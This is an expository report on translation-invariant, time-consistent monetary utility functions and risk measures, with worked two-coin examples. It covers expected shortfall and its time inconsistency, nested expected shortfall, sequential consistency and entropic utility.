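# Time-consistent, translation-invariant (variational) utility functions and their use in measuring risk

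## Payoffs, information and the axioms

A monetary utility function assigns to an uncertain future payoff the sure amount of money that an agent considers equally good. Its negative is a monetary risk measure, which banks and regulators interpret as a capital requirement. The functions treated here are translation invariant, meaning that an extra dollar of sure cash raises the value by exactly one dollar. They are also time-consistent, meaning that an agent who revalues payoffs as news arrives never ranks two payoffs one way today while knowing that she will rank them the other way tomorrow. Most of the literature concerns variational utilities, which take the lowest value, over many probability measures, of the expected payoff plus a penalty that depends on the measure.

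Foellmer and Weber, in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures*, credit the start of the theory to a 1999 paper by Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath. That paper used a single period, in which the agent assesses a position once and then sees the outcome. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (2002), in *Coherent Multiperiod Risk Measurement*, moved to several periods, where supervisors or shareholders may inspect a position before it matures and the firm may need new funds partway through. Valuations made at these intermediate dates can disagree with the first one.

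### A payoff due in two steps

Suppose an agent must value a payoff X today (date 0) and will value it again at date 1. The payoff is due at date 2 and depends on two tosses of a fair coin, one at date 1 and one at date 2.

| First toss | Second toss | Payoff X | Mean of X after the first toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads (HH) | 4 | 2 |
| Heads | Tails (HT) | 0 | 2 |
| Tails | Heads (TH) | 10 | 6 |
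| Tails | Tails (TT) | 2 | 6 |

Everything that follows uses this example. The four sequences HH, HT, TH and TT are the states, and a random payoff is a list of numbers, one for each state. The agent cannot trade between the dates, and only her information changes.

An event tree records that information. It has a root at date 0, two nodes at date 1 (H and T) and four end points at date 2. Artzner and colleagues define the nodes at date t as the smallest events that are known by that date to have happened or not. At node H the agent knows that the state is HH or HT but not which. Probabilists call the growing record of this knowledge a filtration and write F_t for what the agent knows at date t. An amount is "known at date t" if it takes a single value on each date-t node. A payment of 3 if the first toss is heads and 1 if it is tails is known at date 1 but still random at date 0.

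At each node, the conditional expectation E[X | F_t] is the mean of X over the branches still possible from there. At H the remaining payoffs are 4 and 0, with mean 2, and at T they are 10 and 2, with mean 6. At the root the mean is (4 + 0 + 10 + 2)/4 = 4.

All amounts are in multiples of one dollar put into a cash account at date 0, so interest drops out of the formulas. Cheridito, Delbaen and Kupper (2004) spell out this convention in *Dynamic Monetary Risk Measures for Bounded Discrete-Time Processes*. It assumes that the agent can borrow and lend at the same risk-free rate. The tree here is finite. On infinite spaces the same definitions apply to bounded payoffs, with inequalities holding except on events of probability zero and infima replacing minima.

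### Putting a value in money

Utility in economics usually has no unit. An agent's expected utility E[u(X)] ranks payoffs in her order of preference, but the price she puts on a payoff is her certainty equivalent, the sure amount that she ranks equal to it. If u(x) = √x and the payoff at node H is 4 or 0 with equal probability, her expected utility there is (2 + 0)/2 = 1. Her certainty equivalent is also 1, because √1 = 1, so she would give up the gamble, whose mean is 2, for any sure amount above 1.

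If she also receives 5 in cash, she faces 9 or 5, and her certainty equivalent rises by about 5.85, to about 6.85. It rises by more than 5 because this agent becomes less averse to a given gamble as she gets richer. Many economists would call this declining aversion realistic, but a monetary utility excludes it.

U_t(X) is the monetary value that the agent gives to X at date t, given what she knows then. For a monetary utility, the certainty equivalent of X is U_t(X). The associated risk measure is ρ_t = −U_t. Much of the literature uses ρ_t, and some of it uses losses instead of payoffs. In this report, larger values are always better, so we change the signs of results stated the other way.

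A payoff X is acceptable at date t if U_t(X) ≥ 0, and the acceptable payoffs form the acceptance set. U_t(X) is the largest amount the owner can withdraw from X and still leave it acceptable. If the value is negative, say −3, the owner has to put in 3. In risk measurement, a regulator first decides which positions are acceptable, and the risk of a position is the money that someone must add to make it acceptable. The acceptance set and the utility function determine each other, so one can state every axiom in terms of either.

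### The axioms

A monetary utility satisfies the first three conditions below. Concavity is an extra assumption, and locality follows from monotonicity and translation invariance.

- Normalisation: U_t(0) = 0. A contract that pays nothing is worth nothing.
- Monotonicity: if X ≥ Y in every state, then U_t(X) ≥ U_t(Y). A contract that never pays less is worth no less.
- Translation invariance: U_t(X + m) = U_t(X) + m for every amount m known at date t. Cash in hand counts at face value, whatever else the agent owns.
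- Concavity: U_t(λX + (1−λ)Y) ≥ λU_t(X) + (1−λ)U_t(Y) for every share λ between 0 and 1 known at date t. Half of one contract and half of another are together worth at least the average of the two values, so diversifying never hurts.
- Locality: if X and Y pay the same in every state of an event A, and the agent knows at date t whether A has happened, then U_t(X) = U_t(Y) on A. After heads, it no longer matters what the contract would have paid after tails.

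Normalisation loses no generality, since one can always subtract U_t(0). Translation invariance is the substantial assumption. Acciaio and Penner (2009), in *Dynamic risk measures*, point out that it is the only one of their axioms that does not come from classical utility theory, and that the word "monetary" refers to it. They justify it by interpreting U_t(X) as capital. If U_t(X) is the amount the owner of X can withdraw, then adding 5 in cash to X must let her withdraw 5 more.

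The amount m may differ from node to node. At date 1, a bonus of 3 after heads and 1 after tails raises U_1 by 3 at H and by 1 at T. At date 0 the bonus is still uncertain, so translation invariance does not determine how much it changes U_0. *Dynamic coherent risk measures* therefore calls the axiom predictable translation invariance.

Taking X = 0 in the axiom gives U_t(m) = m for every m known at date t. Monotonicity and translation invariance also make U_t continuous. If two payoffs X and Y never differ by more than K, then X lies between Y − K and Y + K, so their values differ by at most K.

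Locality also has a short proof, similar to the one in Cheridito and Kupper (2010), *Composition of Time-Consistent Dynamic Monetary Risk Measures in Discrete Time*. Let X and Y agree on A, and let K be the largest gap between them elsewhere. Then X ≤ Y + Z, where Z pays K outside A and nothing on A. The agent knows Z at date t, so U_t(X) ≤ U_t(Y) + Z. On A, Z is zero, so U_t(X) ≤ U_t(Y), and exchanging X and Y gives the reverse inequality.

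For translation-invariant utilities, concavity follows from a weaker form of the preference for diversification, namely that a mixture of two payoffs is worth at least as much as the worse of the two. Cheridito and Kupper (2009) prove this in a lemma in *Recursiveness of indifference prices and translation-invariant preferences*. The payoffs X − U_t(X) and Y − U_t(Y) both have value zero, so by the weaker condition any mixture of them has value at least zero. By translation invariance, a mixture of X and Y is then worth at least the same mixture of U_t(X) and U_t(Y), which is the concavity inequality.

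A concave monetary utility is coherent if U_t(λX) = λU_t(X) for λ ≥ 0. The 1999 theory assumed this scaling property. Later authors dropped it but kept concavity, so doubling a position can more than double its risk.

### Time consistency

The axioms so far do not connect U_0 with U_1. An agent can satisfy all of them while valuing payoffs at date 0 by their worst outcome and at date 1 by their conditional mean. Let Y pay 1.5 if the first toss is heads and 5.5 if it is tails, whatever the second toss. At date 0 she values X at 0, its lowest payoff, and Y at 1.5, so if she owns X she will pay up to 1.5 to exchange it for Y. At date 1, X has a conditional mean of 2 after heads and 6 after tails, which is 0.5 more than Y pays in each case, so she will pay up to 0.5 to change back. She can end up owning X again and be 2 poorer, even though she knew from the start that she would want to reverse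 the trade.

Time consistency bans such foreseeable reversals. A family of utilities is time-consistent if, for all payoffs X and Y and all dates s before t,

U_t(X) ≥ U_t(Y) in every state implies U_s(X) ≥ U_s(Y) in every state.

Time consistency rules out only preference reversals that the agent can foresee with certainty, so she may still change her mind when she learns something. For example, she may prefer Y today and X after a coin lands heads, provided that she does not also weakly prefer X after tails.

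For monetary utilities the condition is equivalent to an equation,

U_s(X) = U_s(U_t(X)).

On the right side of the equation, the agent first replaces the payoff by its date-t value, a sum of money that depends on the node reached, and then values that sum at date s. To prove the equivalence, first assume time consistency and let Y = U_t(X). The agent knows Y at date t, so U_t(Y) = Y = U_t(X). Since X and Y have equal date-t values in every state, applying the definition of time consistency in both directions gives U_s(X) = U_s(Y), which is the equation. Conversely, assume the equation and let U_t(X) ≥ U_t(Y) in every state. Monotonicity of U_s gives U_s(U_t(X)) ≥ U_s(U_t(Y)), and by the equation this is U_s(X) ≥ U_s(Y).

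The argument also shows that it is enough to require that two payoffs with the same value tomorrow in every state have the same value today. It is enough to check this for consecutive dates, since one can apply the one-step equation repeatedly.

The inconsistent agent violates the equation. The worse of her date-1 values, 2 and 6, is 2, but her direct date-0 value is 0.

Plain conditional expectation is time-consistent by the tower property, which states that the mean of the conditional means is the overall mean. In the running example, ½·2 + ½·6 = 4, which agrees with (4 + 0 + 10 + 2)/4. The probability of a path through the tree is the product of the probabilities of its branches, so averaging in two stages puts the same weight of ¼ on each payoff as averaging at once. Expectation also satisfies every axiom, with equality in concavity, so an agent who uses it is indifferent to risk. Standard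 asset pricing uses the same rule, with prices given by expectations under a suitable probability measure. In their 2009 paper, Cheridito and Kupper take the recursion as the practical merit of such prices, since one can compute them backwards through the tree. The value 4 will serve as the benchmark for the cautious utilities in later sections.

The proof used translation invariance only through the identity U_t(m) = m, and some such identity is necessary. The agent with square-root utility is also time-consistent, again by the tower property, but putting her expected utility back into the same formula would take the square root of an average of square roots, which is meaningless. Her recursion holds for certainty equivalents instead. These are 1 at node H and about 5.24 at node T, and her date-0 certainty equivalent is about 2.70 whether she calculates it from those two figures or directly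 from the four payoffs. She is therefore time-consistent but not translation invariant, and the reverse is true of the agent who switches from worst outcomes to means, so neither property implies the other.

There are weaker notions of consistency, and someone who sets capital requirements may be content with one of them. Acciaio and Penner arrange them by the payoffs Y against which one compares X. If Y ranges over all payoffs, the result is time consistency as above. If Y must be known at the next date, the single equation splits into two inequalities that one can impose separately. One of them, rejection consistency, is

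U_t(X) ≤ U_t(U_{t+1}(X)),

so that today's direct value never exceeds the value computed in two steps. Acciaio and Penner think that this suits a regulator, because it keeps the assessment on the safe side. The inconsistent agent satisfies it, since the worst outcome of a payoff can never exceed its worst conditional mean. As a supervisor of other people's capital she is merely strict at first. It is as a trader that she loses money.

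Comparing X only with constants leaves, on the other side, weak acceptance consistency, which requires that a payoff sure to be acceptable tomorrow is acceptable today. She violates even this condition, because the payoff X − 2 will have value 0 or 4 at date 1 but has value −2 today.

### Building values backwards

The recursion is also a method of construction. In their 2010 paper Cheridito and Kupper begin with one-step utilities. For each date t, let V_t be a monetary utility that turns payoffs known at date t+1 into amounts known at date t. These can be chosen freely. Set U_T(X) = X at the final date T and work back through the tree:

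U_t(X) = V_t(U_{t+1}(X)).

The resulting family is monotone, translation-invariant and normalised because each step is. It is also time-consistent, because a payoff with a higher value at t+1 in every state still has a higher value after applying V_t. Every time-consistent family can be built this way from its restrictions to one-step payoffs. The family is concave exactly when every step is.

Suppose the agent may use either the mean or the worst case for each of two tosses. There are then four consistent families.

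| Rule for first toss | Rule for second toss | Value at H | Value at T | Value at date 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Mean | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Worst case | Mean | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Mean | Worst case | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Worst case | Worst case | 0 | 2 | 0 |

All four are time-consistent, including the two that mix rules, so an agent can use different attitudes at different dates and still be time-consistent. The agent above was inconsistent because she evaluated the second toss by two different rules. Her date-0 rule applied the worst case to both tosses, but her date-1 rule applied the mean to the second. Each row of the table uses only one rule for each toss.

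The backward method makes consistency easy to obtain, but the person who builds a utility this way chooses only the steps, so the date-0 value may be hard to describe except as the result of the calculation. Regulators and investors tend to start instead with a date-0 rule that they find reasonable, and then need to know what it implies for later dates.

### One date fixes the rest

A date-0 utility U_0 extends to at most one consistent family, provided that every possible loss lowers value. This condition, usually called relevance, requires U_0(−ε1_A) < 0 for every ε > 0 and every event A of positive probability, where 1_A is the payoff that is 1 if A happens and 0 otherwise.

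To see why, suppose that two time-consistent families U and W have the same relevant utility function at date 0, and that U_t(X) > W_t(X) for some payoff X on some event A known at date t. Write m for U_t(X) and consider the contract 1_A(X − m), under which the agent receives X and pays m if A happens, and otherwise receives and pays nothing. By locality and translation invariance, its date-t value under U is zero everywhere, so by the recursion its date-0 value is also zero. Under W, its date-t value is at most −ε on A, where ε is the smallest gap between U_t(X) and W_t(X) there, and zero elsewhere. Its date-0 value under W is therefore at most W_0(−ε1_A), which is negative by relevance. But U_0 and W_0 are the same function, so this is impossible.

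The later utilities can even be written down. Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre (2026), in *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures*, prove a formula for losses which in the present sign convention makes U_t(X) the largest m known at date t such that

U_0(1_A(X − m)) ≥ 0 for every event A known at date t.

The value of X at node H is the highest price at which the agent would agree today to buy X if the first toss comes up heads. If U_0 is the plain mean, the contract at price m has value ½(2 − m), so the highest such price is 2, the conditional mean. If U_0 is the worst case, the highest price is 0, the worst payoff after heads. An inconsistent agent who wants to keep her date-0 rule can therefore become consistent only by using the worst case at date 1 as well.

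The argument above needs relevance. Suppose that an agent's date-0 value, U_0, is the mean of the payoffs after heads only. A loss after tails then does not lower U_0, and the recursion holds whatever monetary utility she adopts at node T. Cheridito and Kupper (2009) exclude this case with a stronger condition, strict monotonicity, under which any improvement in any single state raises value. The worst-case rule does not meet that condition (raising the payoff at TH from 10 to 11 leaves its value at 0), but it is relevant, so the argument still applies to it.

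A date-0 rule belongs to at most one time-consistent family, but on a rich enough tree some familiar rules belong to none. One example is expected shortfall, the average over a worst fraction of outcomes.

### The penalty formula

Concave monetary utilities have a common form. On a finite set of states, U is a concave monetary utility exactly when

U(X) = min over Q of { E_Q[X] + c(Q) },

where Q runs over the probability measures on the states, E_Q is the mean computed with Q, and the penalty c(Q) is a non-negative number or infinity whose smallest value is zero. On infinite spaces the formula needs a continuity condition as well, which Delbaen (2009), in *Representation of the penalty function*, includes among the axioms.

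One can read the formula as a game against an adversary who wants the agent's expected payoff to be low. The adversary may replace the true probabilities with any Q, but must then pay the agent c(Q), which is zero for at least one Q. The value of X is the agent's expected payoff under Q plus this payment, when the adversary chooses Q to make the total as small as possible.

The conditional mean of X at date 1 is a payoff of 2 after heads and 6 after tails. Suppose an adversary can move the probability of heads from ½ to q, which adds a penalty of 8(q − ½)² to the agent's expected payoff. The total is 6 − 4q + 8(q − ½)², which is smallest at q = ¾. The distorted mean is then 3 and the penalty is 0.5, so the value is 3.5, half a dollar below the undistorted mean of 4. A larger penalty for the same distortion moves the value closer to 4, while with no penalty the adversary makes heads certain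 and the value drops to 2.

One direction of the result follows directly from the formula. Adding m to X adds m to every E_Q[X] and hence to the minimum, a larger payoff has a larger mean under every Q, and a minimum of affine functions of X is concave. The converse, that every concave monetary utility has such a penalty, is harder to prove, and the proof belongs with the general treatment of penalties. Coherent utilities are the case in which c takes only the values zero and infinity, so the adversary can choose only measures with zero penalty.

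The name "variational" comes from Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*. Their variational preferences have the same form, but with a utility function u applied to the outcomes before taking the mean. They interpret u as the agent's attitude to risk and the penalty c as her attitude to ambiguity (not knowing the right probabilities). Translation invariance in money corresponds to u(x) = x, so the penalty accounts for all of the agent's caution.

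At later dates the same formula holds with conditional expectations and a penalty c_t(Q) that depends on the node. Any penalty with minimum zero defines a valid utility function at a single date, but choosing penalties separately for different dates may make the utilities time-inconsistent. For example, the inconsistent agent's date-0 penalty is zero for every Q, but her date-1 penalty is zero only for measures under which the second coin is fair.

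## Expected shortfall: rankings that reverse over time

The expected shortfall of a payoff is its average over the worst fraction α of probability. It is also called average, conditional or tail value at risk. At α = 1/2, the worst half of the running example consists of the payoffs 0 and 2, so its expected shortfall at date 0 is 1. If the fraction includes only part of an outcome's probability, only that part counts towards the average.

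Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (2007), in *Coherent multiperiod risk adjusted values and Bellman's principle*, define expected shortfall as a worst-case mean. On a finite tree with reference probability P, their definition reads

ES_α(X) = min { E_Q[X] : Q(ω) ≤ P(ω)/α for every state ω }.

The adversary may multiply the probability of any state by at most 1/α, and incurs no penalty for doing so. At α = 1/2, the adversary doubles the probabilities of HT and TT from ¼ to ½, and the mean becomes ½·0 + ½·2 = 1. Expected shortfall is therefore a coherent utility and satisfies all the axioms at any single date.

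Banks use expected shortfall to calculate capital for trading risk. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank capital, defines it in *Calculation of RWA for market risk* (RWA means risk-weighted assets) as the average of all potential losses beyond the value at risk. Value at risk is the loss that a portfolio exceeds only with a small given probability. Banks may use their own models if the national authorities approve. The Committee's *Internal models approach*, in the version effective from January 2023, requires these banks to calculate expected shortfall daily at the 97.5th percentile (α = 0.025). They calculate it for losses over ten days, calibrate it to a period of stress, and scale it up to horizons of up to 120 days for positions that take longer to sell or hedge.

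The ten-day window moves forward every day, so successive Basel figures refer to different future dates. Time consistency concerns successive valuations of the same payoff, due on a fixed date. If expected shortfall is used for these valuations, its ranking of two payoffs can reverse over time.

### A reversal in the running example

At date 1 the agent applies the same rule, with the same α, to the remaining outcomes. At α = 1/2, X is worth 0 after heads (the worse of 4 and 0) and 2 after tails (the worse of 10 and 2). Another payoff, Z, pays 0.5 after heads and 2.5 after tails, regardless of the second toss. At date 1, Z is therefore worth half a dollar more than X in both cases. At date 0, however, Z is worth 0.5, because the worst half of its outcomes are those after heads, while X is worth 1.

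An agent who owns Z will pay up to 0.5 today to exchange it for X. Tomorrow, whichever way the coin lands, she will pay up to 0.5 to exchange X back for Z, so she can end up with Z again and be 1 poorer.

The ranking reverses because the date-0 rule gives heads a different weight for each payoff. The worst half of X contains one state from each branch, so the rule in effect averages the date-1 values 0 and 2 with equal weights. The worst half of Z lies entirely in the heads branch, so heads gets all the weight. If the rule weighted the branches equally for both payoffs, Z would be worth 1.5 and would rank above X at date 0 as well.

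A second source of inconsistency appears in the counterexample that Artzner and colleagues published. They take α = 2/3 and six equally likely states, three after each of two first moves. The payoff is −10, 12 or 14 after an up move, and −20, 22 or 22 after a down move. The worst two thirds of outcomes are −10 and 12 after an up move and −20 and 22 after a down move, with mean 1 in both cases. At date 0, the worst four of the six outcomes are −20, −10, 12 and 14, with mean −1. The position therefore has a negative value today even though its value tomorrow is sure to be positive.

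Here the worst two thirds of all states include all three outcomes of the up branch but only one of the down branch, rather than the worst two of each. The date-0 rule therefore counts the −20 without the 22 that offsets it at date 1. In the running example at α = 1/2, the worst half of all states does consist of the worst halves of the two branches, and the ranking reverses only because of the weights on the branches.

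Value at risk has the same defect. With the sign convention used here, its value at level α is the largest amount m such that X falls below m with probability at most α. At α = 1/4, the agent may ignore the single worst state at date 0, so X is worth 2. At date 1, each remaining outcome has probability ½, too much to ignore, so X is worth 0 after heads and 2 after tails. Z is worth 0.5 at date 0, less than X, but at date 1 it is worth 0.5 more than X after either heads or tails, so the ranking of X and Z reverses as before. *Time-inconsistency of VaR and time-consistent alternatives* (Cheridito and Stadje, 2009) gives examples in which value at risk can lead to dynamically inconsistent behaviour.

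### Changing only the later rule

The agent might keep expected shortfall at date 0 and use some other rule at date 1. Since expected shortfall is relevant, at most one date-1 rule could be time-consistent with it. That rule values X after heads at the highest price she would accept today in a contract to buy X if the first toss comes up heads. At a price m between 0 and 4, the contract pays 4 − m at HH, −m at HT and nothing after tails. Its expected shortfall at α = 1/2 is −m/2, so the highest acceptable price is 0. The same calculation after tails gives 2. These are the date-1 values she already used, so two-step valuation still gives 0 where direct valuation gives 1. Expected shortfall at α = 1/2 therefore belongs to no time-consistent family on this tree.

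*Time Consistency Conditions for Acceptability Measures* (Roorda and Schumacher, 2005) studies this way of deriving later values as a separate condition, called conditional consistency. Under this condition, a payoff is acceptable at a node exactly when the agent would accept today a contract that delivers it only if that node is reached. In the six-state example, the usual date-1 expected shortfall violates conditional consistency. Under the date-1 rule that satisfies it, the position is worth −10 after an up move and −20 after a down move, the worst outcome in each branch. This is because the adversary can give the down branch a probability of ¾ and put the remaining ¼ on the up branch's worst state, which makes that state certain after an up move.

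The result is hardly an improvement. Roorda and Schumacher point out that the position plus 2 in cash is acceptable today, with a value of 1, but is sure to be unacceptable tomorrow, when its value will be −8 or −18.

### Nested expected shortfall

The other repair changes the date-0 rule. Nested expected shortfall uses the backward construction, with expected shortfall as the rule for each step:

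U_t(X) = ES_α(U_{t+1}(X) | F_t).

It is therefore time-consistent, and it is also coherent. Cheridito and Stadje's nested version of value at risk is time-consistent but not coherent.

In the running example, X's date-1 values are 0 and 2, each with probability ½. The worst half is 0, so X is worth 0 at date 0, which is the worst outcome of all. Z is worth 0.5, so the date-0 ranking now agrees with the date-1 ranking.

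In Cheridito and Kupper's description of the probabilities behind this number, the adversary may multiply the probability of each branch, at each node, by up to 1/α. Over two steps at α = 1/2, the probability of HT can rise from ¼ to 1, whereas under the direct rule it can rise only to ½. Cheridito and Kupper also let the level α vary with the date and the node. A level of about 0.59 at each step gives X a value of 1, which makes the nested rule no harsher than the direct one for X. But no choice of levels can match the direct rule for every payoff, because that rule belongs to no time-consistent family.

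### What nesting costs

Over many steps, nested expected shortfall can become far more cautious than its level suggests. Suppose that a payoff is the sum of 100 fair coin tosses, each of which adds or subtracts 1, and let α = 0.8. At each toss the adversary can raise the probability of a loss from 0.5 to 0.625, which lowers the mean by 0.25. Over 100 tosses, these reductions add up to a nested value of −25. Artzner and colleagues give the general formula, in which N tosses are worth −dN if the adversary can lower the mean of each toss by d. They take this to show the role of the time needed to get complete information.

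The direct expected shortfall of the same sum is only about −3.5. Its size grows with the standard deviation, and so with the square root of the number of tosses, while the size of the nested figure grows with the number of tosses itself. If the agent revalues after every ten tosses, the result is in between.

| When the agent values the 100 tosses | Value at date 0 |
|---|---|
| Once, directly | about −3.5 |
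| After every ten tosses | about −11 |
| After every toss | −25 |

The payoff and its distribution are the same in all three rows, so the value depends on how finely the agent divides time. If the agent splits the same overall risk into n smaller tosses and keeps the standard deviation of the sum at 10, the nested value is −2.5√n, which falls without limit as n grows unless α moves towards 1 as the steps get shorter.

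In *Weakly Time Consistent Concave Valuations and their Dual Representations*, Roorda and Schumacher (2015) object that the recursive rule makes capital requirements overly conservative. If a regulator sets expected shortfall at 99.5% per year (α = 0.005), the rule over two years takes the expected shortfall of an expected shortfall. Each step can multiply an outcome's probability by up to 200, so the two together can multiply it by up to 40,000. An outcome with a probability of 1 in 40,000 can then determine the whole requirement, although the regulator meant to look at the worst 1 in 200.

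Nesting does not always lower the value, so the nested rule is not a safe lower bound for the direct one. In the six-state example, the position is worth 1 in both branches at date 1, so its nested value is 1, while its direct value is −1. The order also reverses in the running example at α = 3/4, where X is worth 2 directly and about 2.44 in two steps.

Another drawback is that the nested value is no longer the expected shortfall of the final distribution. Suppose both coins land at date 1 instead of one at each date. The four payoffs and their probabilities are unchanged, but there is only one uncertain step, so the nested value at α = 1/2 is 1 instead of 0. A risk manager who has only a histogram of final outcomes therefore cannot calculate the nested value. Beiglböck and colleagues regard this dependence on timing as legitimate, since how information arrives is part of the risk. They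 prove that, under mild conditions, the time-consistent rules that depend only on the distribution and the arrival of information are exactly the nested ones, where each step depends only on the conditional distribution of the next value. Kupper and Schachermayer (2009) prove in *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions* that only the entropic family and its limits remain if the date-0 value must depend on the final distribution alone.

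### Asking for less consistency

Someone who wants to keep the direct rule can weaken the requirement instead. Weber (2003), in *Distribution-Invariant Risk Measures, Information, and Dynamic Consistency*, imposes two conditions that concern only whether a position is acceptable. They are the weak acceptance consistency already described and weak rejection consistency, which requires that a position sure to be unacceptable tomorrow be unacceptable today.

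The second condition is weaker than Acciaio and Penner's rejection consistency, which requires that today's direct value not exceed the two-step value. The running example violates their requirement at α = 1/2, where the direct value is 1 and the two-step value is 0. A regulator would consider this error unsafe.

Expected shortfall always satisfies weak rejection consistency. The adversary at date 0 can keep the first-step probabilities unchanged and use the worst fraction α within each branch, which never multiplies a state's probability by more than 1/α. Today's value is therefore at most the mean of tomorrow's values, so if those are all negative, today's is too. In the running example with α = 1/2, today's value equals the mean of 0 and 2, which is 1.

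Weak acceptance consistency fails in the six-state example, and it can also fail with two coin tosses. At α = 3/4, a payoff of −1 or 2 after heads and −2 or 4 after tails is worth 0 at both date-1 nodes, so the agent is sure to accept it at date 1. At date 0 its value is the mean of its three worst outcomes, −2, −1 and 2, which is −1/3, so the agent refuses it.

Weber shows which rules satisfy both conditions when the value depends only on the distribution of the payoff. Seen from date 0, that distribution is a mixture of the conditional distributions at the date-1 nodes. Roughly, then, mixtures of acceptable distributions must be acceptable, and mixtures of unacceptable ones unacceptable. Two convex sets that together contain all distributions can be separated by an expectation, so (under technical conditions) there are an increasing loss function ℓ and a threshold z such that X is acceptable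 exactly when

E[ℓ(−X)] ≤ z.

The corresponding utility is the largest m for which X − m is acceptable. Its negative is called utility-based shortfall risk, though it has little to do with expected shortfall. Such a rule satisfies both conditions because the average of numbers that all lie on one side of z lies on that same side.

Value at risk is one of these rules, with ℓ equal to 1 for any positive loss and 0 otherwise, and z = α. A position is then acceptable if it loses money with probability at most α, and if this holds at every node tomorrow, it holds today. So value at risk satisfies both weak conditions, while expected shortfall satisfies only one. This is a drawback of expected shortfall, which otherwise improves on value at risk by rewarding diversification and accounting for the size of extreme losses.

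But a shortfall utility can do those things too. Suppose a position is acceptable if its expected gain is at least twice its expected loss. The resulting utility is coherent and satisfies both weak conditions. It values X at about 1.33 after heads, because an owner who pays that price gains 2.67 or loses 1.33. It values X at about 4.67 after tails, and at 3 at date 0. Applying the utility at date 0 to the values after heads and tails gives about 2.44 instead of 3, so the utility is not time-consistent in the full sense.

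### Sequential consistency

Roorda and Schumacher call the two weak conditions together sequential consistency. A lemma in their 2012 paper, *Membership Conditions for Consistent Families of Risk Measures*, reduces it to checking that today's value lies between the lowest and highest of tomorrow's values. The table applies this test to X.

| Rule | After heads | After tails | Date 0, directly | Date 0, in two steps |
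|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected shortfall, α = 1/2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Expected shortfall, α = 3/4 | 1.33 | 4.67 | 2 | 2.44 |
| Value at risk, α = 1/4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Gains at least twice losses | 1.33 | 4.67 | 3 | 2.44 |

All four rules pass the sequential consistency test for this payoff, but they all fail full time consistency, since the last two columns differ. A sequentially consistent rule must pass for every payoff. On the two-coin tree, expected shortfall at α = 1/2 passes for every payoff, because its date-1 value is the lower payoff in each branch, and its date-0 value, the mean of the two lowest payoffs overall, always lies between the two date-1 values. At α = 3/4, it fails for the payoff that the agent refused above.

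If any improvement in any state raises the date-0 value, sequential consistency implies conditional consistency, so each date-0 rule still has at most one possible update. In their 2015 paper, Roorda and Schumacher note that the weaker conditions lead to the same updates as full consistency and only enlarge the class of date-0 rules that have an update.

Their case for stopping there depends on whether U_t(X) is a price or a reserve. If it is a price, replacing a future position by its future value makes sense, because the owner could sell the position for that amount. If it is a reserve, a single number per node leaves out too much. In the running example, the value after heads is 0 at α = 1/2, so the recursion treats the position there as worthless, although it pays 4 half the time and never loses. They also have a doubt about prices in markets where buying and selling prices differ. A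 cautious valuation there is a bid, the amount for which the owner can sell, but full time consistency lets her exchange the future position for its bid in either direction, so she could also buy at the bid.

A small change at date 0 also makes expected shortfall sequentially consistent. Today's value becomes the worst case over only those probabilities that respect the bound 1/α both from today to the end and from every later node to the end. Later values do not change, and today's value can no longer fall below all of them. The value of the six-state position rises from −1 to 1, and X at α = 1/2 keeps its value of 1. Because the worst case is taken over fewer probabilities, the new rule is never more cautious than ordinary expected shortfall, and its caution does not build up with the number of steps.

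Sequential consistency does not protect the agent who exchanged Z for X and back, since her rule at α = 1/2 was sequentially consistent on the two-coin tree. It prevents a sure change between acceptable and unacceptable, but it permits a sure reversal between two risky payoffs. That seems tolerable for a supervisor who only approves or refuses positions, but it is a serious gap for anyone who plans ahead, including an investor who must decide when to stop. *Time and Dynamic Consistency of Risk Averse Stochastic Programs* (Shapiro and Pichler, 2016) traces back to Richard Bellman the principle that later stages should not change a policy designed at the first stage. A planner who uses expected shortfall to choose between X and Z will want to change her policy after either toss.

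## Entropic utility: exponential certainty equivalents

The entropic utility is the certainty equivalent of an agent with exponential utility. Like nested expected shortfall, it is time-consistent, but its date-0 value depends only on the distribution of the payoff. By Kupper and Schachermayer's theorem, the only relevant monetary utilities with both properties are the entropic utilities and their limits.

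### From exponential utility to a sum of money

Suppose that the agent's utility function is u(x) = (1 − e^(−γx))/γ, where γ > 0 measures her aversion to risk. Her certainty equivalent m satisfies u(m) = E[u(X)]. The constants cancel, leaving e^(−γm) = E[e^(−γX)], and solving for m gives the entropic utility. At date t it is

U_t(X) = −(1/γ) log E[exp(−γX) | F_t],

where log is the natural logarithm. Acciaio and Penner reach the same formula from an acceptance set, by accepting every payoff whose expected exponential utility is at least zero. The entropic utility is therefore also one of Weber's shortfall utilities, with loss function ℓ(x) = e^(γx) and threshold 1.

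Setting γ = log 2 ≈ 0.693 keeps the running example simple, since exp(−γX) is then 2^(−X). This equals 1/16 at HH and 1 at HT, so after heads its mean is 17/32 and X is worth 0.913. After tails its two values are 1/1024 and 1/4, with mean 257/2048, so X is worth 2.994.

Translation invariance takes one line. If the agent knows m at date t, the factor exp(−γm) comes out of the conditional expectation:

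U_t(X + m) = −(1/γ) log( exp(−γm) · E[exp(−γX) | F_t] ) = m + U_t(X).

An extra 5 in cash raises the value after heads from 0.913 to 5.913, whereas it raised the square-root agent's certainty equivalent by 5.85. Among agents who maximise expected utility, only those with exponential or linear utility count cash at face value. Föllmer and Knispel, in *Convex Risk Measures*, credit this result to Bruno de Finetti. For smooth utility functions, a rough argument runs as follows. An agent with wealth x would give up about ½A(x)σ² to avoid a small fair gamble with variance σ², where A(x) = −u″(x)/u′(x) is her absolute risk aversion. If she counts cash at face value, this amount cannot depend on x, so A is a constant γ. Then −u″ = γu′, so u is exponential, or linear when γ = 0.

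### The same value by either route

To check time consistency, rewrite the definition as exp(−γU_t(X)) = E[exp(−γX) | F_t]. For s before t,

U_s(U_t(X)) = −(1/γ) log E[ exp(−γU_t(X)) | F_s ]

= −(1/γ) log E[ E[exp(−γX) | F_t] | F_s ]

= −(1/γ) log E[ exp(−γX) | F_s ] = U_s(X).

The second line substitutes the rewritten definition, and the third uses the tower property. In the example, the mean of 17/32 and 257/2048 is 1345/4096, which is also the mean of the four original numbers. X is therefore worth 1.607 at date 0 whichever way we calculate it.

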